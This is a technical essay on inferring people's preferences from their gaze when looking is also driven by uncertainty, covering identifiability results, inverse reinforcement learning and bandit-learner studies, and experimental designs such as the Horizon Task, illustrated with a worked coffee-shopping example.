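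The noise in a logistic model has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. Suppose each menu has two coffees, and the unpredicted part of their difference in uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.4. Multiplying this by γ gives 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the noise variance and brings it to 3.65. The weights then shrink by a factor of √(3.29/3.65), or 0.95, so the fitted weight on the single-origin label is about 0.85 instead of 0.9.

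This shrinkage remains even when uncertainty is unrelated to the features. The same problem occurs in randomised medical trials, where treatment is unrelated to the patients' other characteristics by design. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains that a logistic model that leaves out those characteristics still gives a biased estimate of the treatment effect. For gaze, shrinkage is the lesser problem, because it reduces all the weights by roughly the same proportion and the scale of a reward is arbitrary. It matters when an analyst compares two people and concludes that the one with smaller weights cares less.

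A wrong feature weight does the most harm when something acts on it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models on comparisons between behaviours in simulated tasks, then trained agents to maximise the learned rewards. In three tasks, the reward models predicted held-out comparisons well, yet the agents performed poorly and the models scored their behaviour above an expert's. More data did not fix the problem in those three tasks but largely fixed it in others. By analogy, a shop that used the shopper's fitted weights to choose its stock would fill its shelves with unfamiliar single-origin coffees, and checking how well the model predicted her next look would not have revealed the error.

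### Why value and uncertainty are correlated

The effect on a whole ranking depends on how uncertainty varies with value. If U changes on average by s for each unit of V, fitted rewards change on average by 1 + (γ/β)s. The fitted rewards of good and bad options are therefore too close together when s is negative and too far apart when s is positive.

People tend to go back to things they like and so learn more about them, which makes s negative. Suppose the exchange rate is 1.5. If U falls by 0.3 for each unit of value, the fitted differences are on average 55% of the true ones. If U falls by more than 0.67 per unit, the fitted ranking is reversed on average.

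Returning to good options also distorts beliefs about bad ones. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) analyses a learner who takes fewer further samples after a bad start. Suppose a coffee's true value is 0 and a shopper's first cup is equally likely to seem like +1 or −1. She drinks three more cups if the first was good, but only one more if it was bad. If she averages all her cups, the first counts for a quarter of her estimate when it was good and half when it was bad, so her estimate averages −0.125 instead of 0. She therefore tends to underrate the coffees she knows least about, and even a perfect reading of her gaze would recover her low estimate rather than how much she would enjoy the coffee if she kept drinking it.

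Optimism about new things has the opposite effect. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, had 15 adults choose repeatedly among four landscape pictures, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1. The participants had seen half of the pictures beforehand, but without payoffs, so they knew no more about how well those pictures paid than about the new ones. The researchers fitted a softmax choice model based on learned values, with separate starting values of £0.41 for new pictures and £0.37 for familiar ones (p = 0.01), though the two sets paid equally well on average.

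These data are choices rather than fixations, but the fit shows how a value-only model handles novelty. The model has no other term for the attraction to new pictures, so it represents that attraction as a higher expected payoff. Participants may have expected new pictures to pay more, or they may have been drawn to them for some other reason, and either would raise the fitted starting value. If they did expect more, the estimate describes their beliefs accurately and is wrong only about the payoffs. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, avoid this ambiguity by explicitly setting out to infer the learner's beliefs. An analyst of gaze must also decide whether to infer what people currently expect or what they would enjoy.

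Value and uncertainty are also related in ratings of snacks. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, asked people how pleased they would be to eat each of 150 snacks and how sure they were of each answer. Among the 44 people included in the analysis, certainty rose with value (average rank correlation 0.25), but the relationship was U-shaped. People were nearly always sure about snacks they rated very high or very low, while a middling rating could mean either indifference or that they didn't know. Part of this pattern may come from the slider, which stopped at both ends.

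With a U-shape, the inflation is concentrated in the middle of the ranking and may not show up in a correlation coefficient at all. Of the three coffees, B is the uncertain one and its value is halfway between the other two, so the correlation between value and uncertainty is exactly zero, yet the fit overstates B by 1.2. A low correlation is therefore no evidence that the value-only model is accurate for individual options. The correlation can also differ between people when its average is near zero, as in the shock task of Wise and colleagues, where its standard deviation between participants was 0.28.

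Lee and Coricelli also found that people preferred snacks they were sure about. With value held fixed, a standard deviation of certainty affected choice about a ninth as much as a standard deviation of value. Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, model this preference by defining an item's utility as its estimated value minus a penalty proportional to U. If uncertainty makes people look at an item more but choose it less, the gap between gaze and choice is wider than the inflation formula alone implies. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of U, the shopper would choose as if B were 0.9 worse than A, but the value inferred from her gaze would be 0.7 higher for B.

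Lee and Coricelli did not track gaze, and they left open whether people look more at options they are unsure of or at options they are sure of. If people look more at options they are sure of, γ is negative and every error above changes sign. With γ = −1, the fit would put B 0.3 below C, when B is really 0.5 above C. The overestimate for well-known brands in the smartphone study was in this direction. A negative γ combined with the usual negative s also spreads the estimated rewards further apart, so the fit overstates a familiar favourite's lead over its rivals.

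### How the inflation fades with familiarity

A person's uncertainty about a product should fall as they get to know it, even if they continue to like it. Under the belief model of Callaway and colleagues, the inflation should therefore shrink predictably. The table uses the earlier figures for B, with a starting uncertainty of 1 and sample noise of 2. It assumes that the shopper's estimate of B's value stays at 1.5 and that A and C don't change.

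| Samples of B | U | Inflation | Fitted value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 2.26 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 96 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.50 |

At the eleventh sample, B's value falls below A's, which is 2.0. The ranking is right from then on, although B's value stays too high for a long time.

A first diagnostic is therefore to group the fixations by how much experience the person had with each new option, fit the value-only model separately to each group, and check whether the fitted rewards of new options fall towards a stable level as experience increases. Because β may differ between groups, it helps to measure the fall relative to the gap between the fitted rewards of two options that were familiar throughout, such as A and C.

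In *Ecological Origins of Object Salience*, Ghazizadeh, Griggs and Hikosaka (2016) let four monkeys look freely at groups of four abstract patterns for three seconds at a time, with no reward for looking at any of them. At first, new patterns drew the monkeys' eyes about as strongly as patterns that had brought large amounts of juice in earlier training. After 15 trials, in which each pattern appeared seven or eight times, the bias towards new patterns had disappeared. The bias towards the juice patterns had not changed, and in a separate test it was still present after 45 trials. Novel monkey faces lost their attraction about three times more slowly than novel patterns, so how long a test must run for the novelty bias to fade depends on the material.

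Choices show a similar decline. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, exploratory choices fell from 58% just after a new option appeared to 31% at the end of the phase. But the researchers used a learning model to classify choices as exploratory, and that model's bonus for exploring is probably built to shrink with experience, which would guarantee some of the decline.

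A fitted reward can also fall with experience because the shopper tried the new coffee and found it disappointing. If people's expectations are unbiased, disappointments and pleasant surprises should cancel out over many new products, so an average fall suggests that the model inflated the rewards or that people were too optimistic at first. The average has to include products that people gave up on, because the ones they kept buying mostly turned out well.

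An inferred reward that holds steady over a session is harder to interpret. The monkeys in Cavanagh and colleagues' study kept their gaze bias towards new pictures all session but did not prefer to choose them. Ghazizadeh and colleagues found that patterns associated with a puff of air to the eye drew more first looks than neutral ones, and this bias also lasted all session. Their monkeys avoided those patterns when they had to choose.

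## When the data can separate preference from information-seeking

If a person's uncertainty about an item never changes, a steady fitted reward for it could be any mixture of value and uncertainty, and more data of the same kind won't determine the proportions. Before fitting an additive model, an analyst should check whether the dataset can separate the two. Several of these checks need only the menus, the items' features and the person's uncertainty about each item, so the analyst can run them before looking at any fixations.

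### Why fixed uncertainty leaves preference undetermined

Call βV_i + γU_i the score of item i. In the additive model, the ratio of looks at two items on a menu depends only on the difference between their scores. Now replace the true uncertainty weight γ with any other number γ′, and replace the values with

V′_i = V_i + ((γ − γ′)/β)U_i

The new score is βV′_i + γ′U_i = βV_i + (γ − γ′)U_i + γ′U_i = βV_i + γU_i, which is the old score. The new values and weight therefore predict the same fixations as the true ones on every menu. The value-only fit of the previous section is the case γ′ = 0.

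For the three coffees, with β = 1 and a true γ of 1.5, every row of this table predicts that A, B and C will get about 30%, 60% and 11% of the looks:

| Assumed γ′ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.30 | B, A, C |
| 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 1.15 | B, A, C |
| 1.5 (true) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | A, C, B |

The new coffee can rank first, second or last, but A is 1.0 above C in every row because the shopper is equally uncertain about both. Comparisons between equally uncertain items are therefore reliable even when no other comparison is.

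More menus don't help. B gets about twice as many looks as A on any menu that contains both, so a second such menu only measures the same ratio again. A menu with a new item D reveals D's score, but D brings an unknown value of its own. With n items, the data can reveal at most n − 1 differences between scores, while the analyst needs n − 1 differences between values and also γ. She is always one number short. (A mixture model does not keep these ratios fixed, so varied menus do help there.)

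In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) say that a model of behaviour determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when one of those transformations turns one reward into the other. Under this definition, the additive model with fixed uncertainties determines the reward only up to adding a constant, changing the scale, and adding any multiple of U.

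A Bayesian analysis has the same problem. The likelihood is the same in every row of the table, so an analyst who considers the first row twice as probable as the third before seeing any looks will still consider it twice as probable after seeing a million.

Software may report a precise estimate of γ even when the data cannot determine it. Many hierarchical models give all the values the same bell-shaped prior, regardless of uncertainty. This prior assumes that value and uncertainty are unrelated, so the fit attributes any relationship between score and uncertainty to γ. If value actually falls by 0.5 for each unit of uncertainty, the estimate of γ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. With 200 products, a standard deviation of 0.4 in uncertainty, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the part of value unrelated to uncertainty, the 95% interval would be about 1.0 ± 0.17. The interval is narrow only because the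 prior fixes the point on the line. An analyst can detect this by refitting the model with a prior in which value and uncertainty are correlated and checking whether the estimate of γ changes.

### The same item at different levels of uncertainty

If a person's uncertainty about an item changes but her estimate of its value does not, we can calculate γ from the change in where she looks. Suppose the shopper's uncertainty about B falls from 1.0 to 0.5 while her estimate of its value stays at 1.5. On a menu of B and C, the logarithm of the ratio of looks at B to looks at C falls from 1.70 to 0.95. Dividing this drop of 0.75 by the 0.5 drop in uncertainty gives 1.5, the true γ.

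The uncertainty of some items has to change by more than that of others, since a change common to the whole menu cancels out of the softmax. Write U_it for the person's uncertainty about item i on menu t. If values are fixed, γ is identifiable unless

U_it = a_i + b_t

for some set of numbers a_i, one for each item, and b_t, one for each menu. To test this, the analyst can regress uncertainty on indicator variables for the items and the menus and inspect what is left over. If nothing is left, she should not fit the model. If a little is left, the estimate of γ will be imprecise, because its standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the remainder.

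Even a good remainder requires a lot of data. In the example, 1,000 independent looks at each level of uncertainty give a 95% interval of 1.5 ± 0.44. With 100 looks at each level, the interval is 1.5 ± 1.4, which barely excludes zero.

Learning usually changes V as well as the uncertainty, because V in the likelihood is estimated value. Suppose an item's true value is 2, and a person starts with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. Halving her uncertainty quadruples the precision of her belief, so the new evidence accounts for three quarters of the new precision. On average, her estimate therefore moves from 0 to 1.5.

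| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected estimate of value | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Score (β = 1, γ = 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25 | +0.75 |

The person looks at the item more as it becomes less uncertain. An analyst who assumes that the item's value stayed fixed would divide +0.75 by −0.5 and get γ = −1.5, which has the right magnitude but the wrong sign, and would conclude that the person avoids looking at uncertain items.

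More generally, if m is the estimate at the start and uncertainty falls from U₁ to U₂, the naive comparison returns on average

γ − β(V − m)(U₁ + U₂)/U₁²

The error depends on how far the item's true value is from what the person expected. For an item with a true value of −2, the same comparison gives γ = 4.5. Measuring the change over a smaller step makes the naive estimate slightly worse. For the good item, it approaches −2.5 as U₂ approaches U₁ = 1.

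One remedy is to average over many items, including those that people gave up on, so that good and bad surprises cancel, as −1.5 and 4.5 average to 1.5. The analyst should average the log ratios of separate items rather than take the logarithm of pooled counts, which is a different quantity. Even if people's initial expectations are right on average, the estimate for a typical item moves by about 0.87 as uncertainty halves, so the naive γ varies between items with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 therefore takes about 50 items, however many looks each one gets. Averaging also does not remove a general bias in expectations. If people overrate new items by 0.2, the average is 1.8.

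If the analyst knows what the person saw, she can reconstruct the estimate. In a task with visible payoffs, a learning model such as the Kalman filter gives the estimated value and the uncertainty on every trial, and both can enter the likelihood. With products on a shelf, the samples are inside the person's head, but the belief model still predicts how the estimate moves on average. The expected score at uncertainty U, for someone who started at U₀ with an estimate of m, is

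βV − β(V − m)U²/U₀² + γU

The effect of learning about value is proportional to U², and the effect of information-seeking is proportional to U, so three levels of uncertainty are enough in principle to separate them. But at uncertainties of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, U and U² have a correlation of 0.98, which makes the standard error of γ 5.7 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The result also depends on the belief model having exactly the right curve, which is a strong assumption.

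A more direct remedy is to ask people for their estimates. Wise and colleagues, for example, had participants rate the chance of a shock on every trial. The analyst can then enter the ratings as values or compare only periods in which an item's rating stayed the same. Errors in the ratings reintroduce some of the original bias.

Uncertainty can also rise when values drift over time. A person who hasn't tried an option recently should become less sure of its value, but if the drift is equally likely to go either way, her estimate should stay the same. Her looks at options she has neglected for different lengths of time then provide the variation the test needs, without the trap. This fails if she expects neglected options to drift back towards an average, because her estimates then change too. An experimenter can also create suitable variation through task design.

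### Features that do not span uncertainty

A dataset in which every item's uncertainty is fixed can still be informative if the analyst is willing to restrict the reward. Suppose value is a weighted sum of K features, such as price, roast and origin, rather than a free number for every item. Make a table with one row for each pair of items that share a menu. In its columns put the pair's differences in the K features and, last, its difference in uncertainty. The feature weights and γ are identifiable, up to the usual scale, exactly when this table has rank K + 1, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. If the menus link all the items, the condition fails exactly when some constant c and coefficients d_k satisfy

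U_i = c + Σ_k d_k x_ik

for every item i. In that case the features span uncertainty, and adding ((γ − γ′)/β)d_k to each feature weight again produces the same looks with a different γ′. Giving each item its own free value is the same as giving it its own feature. Such features always span a fixed uncertainty, so the impossibility result is a special case of the rank condition.

Suppose the only feature is a single-origin label, and the shopper's uncertainty is 0.2 for every blend and 0.6 for every single-origin coffee. The label then predicts uncertainty perfectly, the table has rank 1 instead of 2, and no number of fixations can separate a taste for single-origin coffee from curiosity about it. Now suppose the shopper is also offered two more single-origin coffees, one that she drinks daily (U = 0.2) and one that she has never tried (U = 1.0). The model assigns them the same value, so any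 difference in looks must come from uncertainty. The log ratio of looks at the new coffee to looks at the familiar one should be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and dividing by the difference in uncertainty, 0.8, gives the correct γ of 1.5.

That inference depends on the assumption that the features capture value. The shopper may have avoided the second coffee because she dislikes the brand. If that makes it worth 0.4 less to her, the log ratio is 0.8 and the fitted γ is 1.0. The part of value that the features miss will often be correlated with uncertainty in this way.

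Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a comparable rank condition for behaviour over many steps, and find that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. They also warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in the inputs. This problem affects gaze data because measured uncertainties contain noise. The noise alone will usually make the table full rank, so the test will pass when it shouldn't.

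It is better to measure how much of the variance in uncertainty the features explain. If they explain 95%, the standard error of γ is about 4.5 times what it would be if they explained none. If the unexplained part is no bigger than the noise in the uncertainty measurements, the analyst should treat the condition as failed. Cao and colleagues recommend a similar check for their own identification result, based on the ratio between the largest and smallest relevant singular values of the system of equations. When this ratio is large, small errors in the data become large errors in the reward.

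### A second source for value or for the uncertainty weight

An analyst can also use information from outside the gaze data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review a similar problem in economics, where behaviour depends on both preferences and beliefs, and the two can generally be only partially identified from it. Beliefs become identifiable when the reward is known independently, as in tennis, where a server is trying to win.

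For gaze, knowing the values of a few calibration items is enough to estimate the weights on value and uncertainty. The difference between two items' scores is β(V_i − V_j) + γ(U_i − U_j). Only β and γ are unknown, so three items suffice if their (V, U) points don't lie on a straight line. With the coffees, A and C differ in value by 1.0 and have the same uncertainty, so their log ratio of 1.0 gives β = 1. B exceeds C by 0.5 in value and 0.8 in uncertainty, so their log ratio of 1.7 gives γ = (1.7 − 0.5)/0.8 = 1.5. The analyst can then calculate any other item's value from its score and uncertainty, provided the same weights apply.

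Value had less influence on the monkeys' first looks at unfamiliar pictures than at familiar ones, so a calibration set should include both new and familiar items.

Adding choice data separates preference from information-seeking only if the analyst knows how uncertainty affects choices. Suppose choices also follow an additive model, with weight β_c on value and γ_c on uncertainty. If we add k units of value to every item for each unit of its uncertainty, lower γ by βk and lower γ_c by β_c k, the predicted fixations and choices stay the same. Combining the two records therefore identifies only the difference γ/β − γ_c/β_c.

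For example, suppose the shopper chooses as though each unit of uncertainty lowered an item's value by 0.5 units, the penalty used in the previous section. An analyst who assumes her choices reflect only value will estimate that B is 0.1 above C, and will then need a γ of 2.0 to explain the looks. In fact B is 0.5 above C and γ is 1.5. The analyst has correctly measured the gap between looking and choosing, but has attributed all of it to looking. This error may not matter for predicting what the shopper will buy while B is still new, because the penalty affects the purchase. It does matter if the analyst wants to know how much the shopper will like B once she is familiar with it.

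In theory, setting γ to a value estimated from other data works equally well, because a known γ leaves only one row of the table of coffees. The estimate would have to come from the same person doing a similar task.

### What watching a learner can reveal

Someone who is still learning supplies the variation in uncertainty automatically, and researchers have recently studied how much an observer can infer from watching her. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. They show that this property alone lets an observer find out which action is best but, in general, nothing more. Their proof uses a learner who takes action 1 every time. This is optimal both if only action 1 gives a reward and if all the actions give the same reward,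 so no method can tell the two cases apart.

The observer does better when the learner chooses by a softmax of her current estimates and those estimates converge on the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then recover all the differences in reward by taking the logarithm of each action's share of the actions so far and dividing by β, which must be known. This is the value-only model applied to pooled counts, yet the previous section showed that more fixations don't correct that model.

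The two results are compatible because the earlier one held uncertainty fixed. A person who follows the additive model is mathematically equivalent to a softmax learner whose current estimate is V + (γ/β)U. If U shrinks towards zero for every option, these estimates converge on the true values and the theorem applies. So a longer recording does help when looking makes people familiar with every option.

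It helps slowly, because pooling includes all the early looks. After 96 samples of B, the shopper's uncertainty has fallen to 0.2, but its average over those samples is 0.33, so pooling still overstates B by about 0.2 relative to A and C. The guarantee also weakens as the least-chosen action becomes rarer. If a person soon stops looking at an option, they remain uncertain about it, so the observer can't cleanly separate their preference for it from information-seeking.

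Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any method that estimates true payoffs from a learner's actions. They consider bandits whose options pay with probabilities between 25% and 75%. For any such task there is a similar one such that, in at least one of the two, the expected error for an inferior option is at least

(1/16) × 1/√n

where n is the number of times the learner is expected to try it (for n of at least 1). The constant is small, and what matters is the rate: halving the floor takes four times as many tries. The bound would hold even if the observer saw the payoffs, because an observer cannot learn more about an option than its samples contain. In the coffee example, the shopper is still unsure of B's value by 0.5 after 12 samples, and someone who could read her belief perfectly would be no better informed about how much she will come to like it.

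Exploration does not always reveal how much the options differ in value, either. Guo and colleagues give the example of an explore-then-commit learner, who tries options at random for a period proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the total number of rounds, and then stays with whichever has given the best rewards. This strategy has low regret, but the random phase would look the same whatever the rewards were, so an observer can learn which option was best but not by how much. A shopper who reads every packet from left to right and then stares at her favourite would produce the same kind of data. An analyst can test for this by checking whether early looks depend on what the person has learned so far. If the looks follow a fixed order, the analyst should not use them to estimate value.

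The learners that reveal their rewards explore in response to payoffs. An upper confidence bound learner, for example, adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and always takes the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the option is tried. When the learner switches options, the two totals must be nearly equal, so the difference in average payoff is nearly the difference in bonuses, which depends only on how many times each option has been tried. In the standard version the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the option has been tried and T is the total number of tries. If T is 1,000 and a switch occurs when one option has had 50 tries and the other 950, the bonuses are 0.53 and 0.12, and the first option's average payoff is about 0.41 lower.

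The error of Guo and colleagues' estimators shrinks at the best possible rate for this type of learner and for one that eliminates options one by one, but only if the observer knows the bonus formula. The bonus plays the same role as γU in the additive model, so knowing its formula amounts to knowing γ. An observer who believed the bonus was twice its actual size would infer a gap of 0.81 from the same switch.

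Petriconi and colleagues infer the learner's beliefs and relax some of these assumptions. They start from the fact that the precision formula from the first section doesn't depend on the values the person observed. Any analyst of gaze who knows the person's initial uncertainty, the noise in each sample and the full sampling history can therefore calculate U for every option at every moment.

Only the estimated values remain unknown. Petriconi and colleagues assume that the learner picks option i with probability

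q_i = F((V_i − κ)/U_i)

where F is a known, increasing function between 0 and 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule approximates Thompson sampling, a strategy that picks each option as often as the learner believes it to be the best. To invert it, write z_i for the number at which F equals q_i. Then V_i − κ = z_iU_i, and subtracting one option from another removes κ:

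V_i − V_j = z_iU_i − z_jU_j

Suppose F is the cumulative normal distribution and the shopper chooses among the three coffees by this rule. She picks A about 66% of the time and B about 34%, so z is 0.41 for A and −0.41 for B. The estimated gap between A and B is then 0.41 × 0.2 + 0.41 × 1.0, or about 0.5, which matches the true gap. The method needs no second level of uncertainty and no features, because the rule has no free uncertainty weight and specifies exactly how uncertainty affects behaviour. Like Guo and colleagues' method, it therefore assumes the quantity that an analyst of gaze most needs to estimate.

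The inversion fails for C. The rule gives C a probability of about two in a million, so someone who observes 1,000 choices will almost certainly never see it chosen, and the same would be true if C were worth much less. As choices concentrate on one option, very different gaps between options produce nearly identical behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which both the chosen option and the learner's overall favourite have a reasonable probability.

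They also need to know the probabilities, which are hard to estimate from a single choice. In one set of simulations, the learner kept its beliefs fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices while the observer counted its choices. At 95% confidence, their bound puts the estimated probabilities within about 9 percentage points of the truth for batches of 500 in a run of 20,000 choices, and about 4 points for batches of 2,000. A person would learn something over 500 fixations on a shelf, so with gaze the analyst would have to pool people with similar beliefs or assume that beliefs change smoothly from look to look.

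### Changing the environment

Planning ahead adds the ambiguity between immediate and later reward described in the first section. Cao and colleagues show that, in a single environment, for any assignment of future value to the states, exactly one reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal. With 3 states and 3 actions in each, the reward consists of 9 numbers and the behaviour supplies only 6, leaving 3 free.

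Their solution is to observe behaviour that serves the same reward under two different discount factors (the weight given to later rewards) or in two sufficiently different environments. The immediate reward stays the same while the future part changes, so comparing the two sets of behaviour separates the immediate reward from the future part. If this works for a pair of environments, they call the pair value-distinguishing, and the reward can be recovered up to a constant.

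Rolland and colleagues turn that property into an equivalent rank condition that a computer can check. When only the discount factor differs, the condition requires that different actions lead to sufficiently varied states. They also prove that if some part of the situation changes independently of everything else, no number of observed agents can identify the full reward. The time left in a trial would be an example. This ambiguity may be harmless for gaze, since it adds the same amount to every option at a given moment and doesn't change the differences between them.

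These results assume that people discount the future exponentially, by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate point out that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at time t has weight 1/(1 + kt), fits human behaviour better. It can lead people to abandon their plans, as when someone buys a gym membership and then doesn't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that observing an agent that discounts hyperbolically does not generally reveal enough about its reward to work out the best course of action.

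An analyst who can choose the environments may need only a few. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can rearrange the consequences of every action. She first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, comparing many pairs of states in each experiment. She then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. For 64 states and an accuracy of about 1%, this takes about 19 experiments: 6 to find the best state, 6 to find the worst and 7 to find the switching points for the rest.

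More realistically, an experimenter can choose only from a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh suggest choosing, at each step, the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, and they prove that this needs only modestly more experiments than the best possible plan. In their simulated mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze still had an error above 5.

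Their experimenter has an advantage over an analyst of gaze because the simulated agent acts only to obtain reward. If looks follow the additive model and uncertainties are fixed, changing the menu cannot rule out any values on the line of equivalent values, so even an efficient search through menus would not narrow them down. The search has to include environments that change how uncertain people are or how much they gain by looking.

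### From actions to fixations

The argument about equivalent values and the rank condition for features follow from the algebra of the softmax, so they apply to fixations just as they do to choices, as long as the additive model is right. A limit like Guo and colleagues' should also hold, since a person's fixations can depend on an item's true value only through what she has learned about it. But the count must include everything she has learned from, including peripheral glimpses, advertisements and past purchases.

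Calculating uncertainty from sampling history runs into the same problem. In a bandit task, each choice yields one payoff and the record of payoffs is complete. But a fixation yields several noisy samples, and much of a shopper's experience came before the recording. The calculation is therefore most reliable for items the experimenter introduced, and it is guesswork for brands the person has known for years.

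Gaze may follow a rule like the one Petriconi and colleagues invert, but this is still conjecture. Their tests used simulated algorithms, and the learners in Guo and colleagues' experiments were also algorithms.

To apply Cao and colleagues' theorem to gaze, the analyst would have to treat the person's beliefs as the state, though those beliefs cannot be observed. The two environments might be one where a shopper is about to choose a coffee and one where somebody else has already chosen for the shopper. Comparing them could separate the immediate appeal of looking at a coffee from the usefulness of doing so. But the theorem would recover the reward of looking at something rather than the reward of having it, and the two had opposite signs in the shock experiment.

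## Designing a task that separates value from uncertainty

Data that meet the rank condition can still give very imprecise estimates, because value and uncertainty may still be highly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, including both in a regression multiplies the variances of the estimated value weight and the estimated γ by 1/(1 − ρ²). Only differences within a menu affect looks, so ρ is the correlation between differences in value and differences in uncertainty. The table shows how many trials are needed to match the precision of 300 trials with ρ = 0, and how long they take at eight seconds each.

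| Correlation ρ | Variance multiplied by | Trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 400 | 53 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,580 | 3.5 hours |
| 0.99 | 50 | 15,100 | 34 hours |

The formula is exact for linear regression and a good approximation for a softmax. Even when the correlation is low, γ is hard to estimate if uncertainty hardly varies. Halving the spread of the differences in uncertainty quadruples the variance of the estimate of γ, which requires as many extra trials to offset as raising ρ from 0 to 0.87.

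### Deciding what people learn

An experimenter can stop people from learning most about the options they like by deciding how often they sample each one. The Horizon Task does this at the start of each game. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes a version in which participants played 160 games, each with two new slot machines. One machine paid more on average, and each machine's payoffs varied around its average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The computer dictated the first four plays, assigning one to one machine and three to the other in some games, and two to each in the others. Participants then had either one or six free choices.

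If a player starts with no idea of the payoffs, U is 8/√n after n plays, which is 8 points for a machine she has played once and 4.6 for one she has played three times. If she has played each machine twice, U is 5.7 for both. The number of forced plays doesn't depend on the payoffs, so information and value are almost uncorrelated at the first free choice. But the correlation returns within a few free choices, as people start to favour the better machine, so Zajkowski and colleagues based most of their analysis on the first free choice. A long game therefore yields only one clean observation.

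Forced plays leave another confound, the person's expectations before the game. Suppose her belief about each machine starts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she expects 5 points more than the analyst assumes, her estimate is 2.0 points higher for a machine she has played once, but only 0.9 higher for one she has played three times. The less familiar machine's 1.1-point advantage looks exactly like information-seeking. With 10 and 30 forced plays, the advantage would shrink to 0.2 points, but the difference in U would also shrink, from 2.1 to 1.0.

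Zajkowski and colleagues found this trade-off in their estimates. They used magnetic pulses to inhibit part of the frontal cortex in 25 people and measured the information bonus, the number of points people add to a machine's value because it is less familiar. With six choices left, the pulses reduced the bonus by about 4.8 points and had no clear effect on the randomness of choices. Changes in the bonus correlated strongly with changes in the estimated starting expectation. But the correlation disappeared when they subtracted the bonus with one choice left from the bonus with six. A wrong starting expectation affects both bonuses similarly, so the subtraction largely cancels its effect.

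Researchers in France used forced choices repeatedly within a much longer task. In each block of 96 trials, their 56 participants chose between the same two options, alternating 4 forced choices with 8 free ones. Each option's average payoff was 30, 50 or 70 points and changed to another level about every 24 trials, independently of the other option. Payoffs varied around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points in one half of the block and 20 in the other. The standard deviation was always the same for both options, so they never differed in risk. Because the blocks were long, neither option stayed novel.

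The forced choices removed the negative correlation between value and uncertainty, but it built up again during each free period. The first free choices after a forced period are therefore the most informative.

On average, participants slightly avoided the more uncertain option (standardized weight = −0.07, standard error = 0.03), but some consistently sought uncertainty and others avoided it. These differences were fairly stable, since weights estimated from two sessions on different days correlated at 0.49. More anxious participants also tended to avoid uncertainty more (r = −0.32). An experiment therefore needs enough trials to estimate γ for each person, not just the average.

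The effect of uncertainty was nevertheless small. Removing relative uncertainty from the model lowered the average probability the model assigned to participants' actual choices by 0.11 percentage points. Removing expected reward lowered it by 7.28 points, and removing the tendency to repeat the previous choice lowered it by 5.72.

Habits had such a large effect that leaving them out of the model inflated the estimated effect of uncertainty. These habits were a tendency to repeat the last choice and a tendency to stay after a good surprise and switch after a bad one. Someone who repeats choices out of habit keeps taking the option she knows better and so appears to avoid uncertainty, while someone who switches after one bad payoff often moves to an option she knows less well and so appears curious. Participants also relied more on staying and switching when they were more uncertain.

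People have similar gaze habits, such as staying on the same item or starting on the left, so a model of fixations needs terms for them. This experiment can't show how large those terms should be, because participants were told to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen.

An experimenter can also show the outcome of every option on every trial, so that what people learn doesn't depend on what they choose. Wise and colleagues did this in their shock experiment. In each block of 40 trials, one picture had a stable shock probability and the other had a changing one. They used their learning model to calculate the correlation between value and uncertainty for each participant.

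The average correlation was −0.001, but the standard deviation across people was 0.28. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 7% of people would have one above 0.5 or below −0.5. Correlations of that size reduce precision only slightly. The larger problem is bias if the analyst omits uncertainty or measures it badly. With standardized predictors, omitting uncertainty biases a person's value weight by ργ, so the weight is too high by half of γ at a correlation of 0.5 and too low by the same amount at −0.5. These individual biases remain even when the average correlation is zero, so the analyst has to check the correlation for each person.

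Even a correlation of zero for each person may not be enough to separate value from uncertainty when the values are probabilities, because U then depends largely on how close the estimate is to one half. A person who liked looking at middling probabilities would be hard to distinguish from one drawn to uncertainty. Payoffs whose noise does not depend on their average avoid this problem.

### Changing what there is to gain from information

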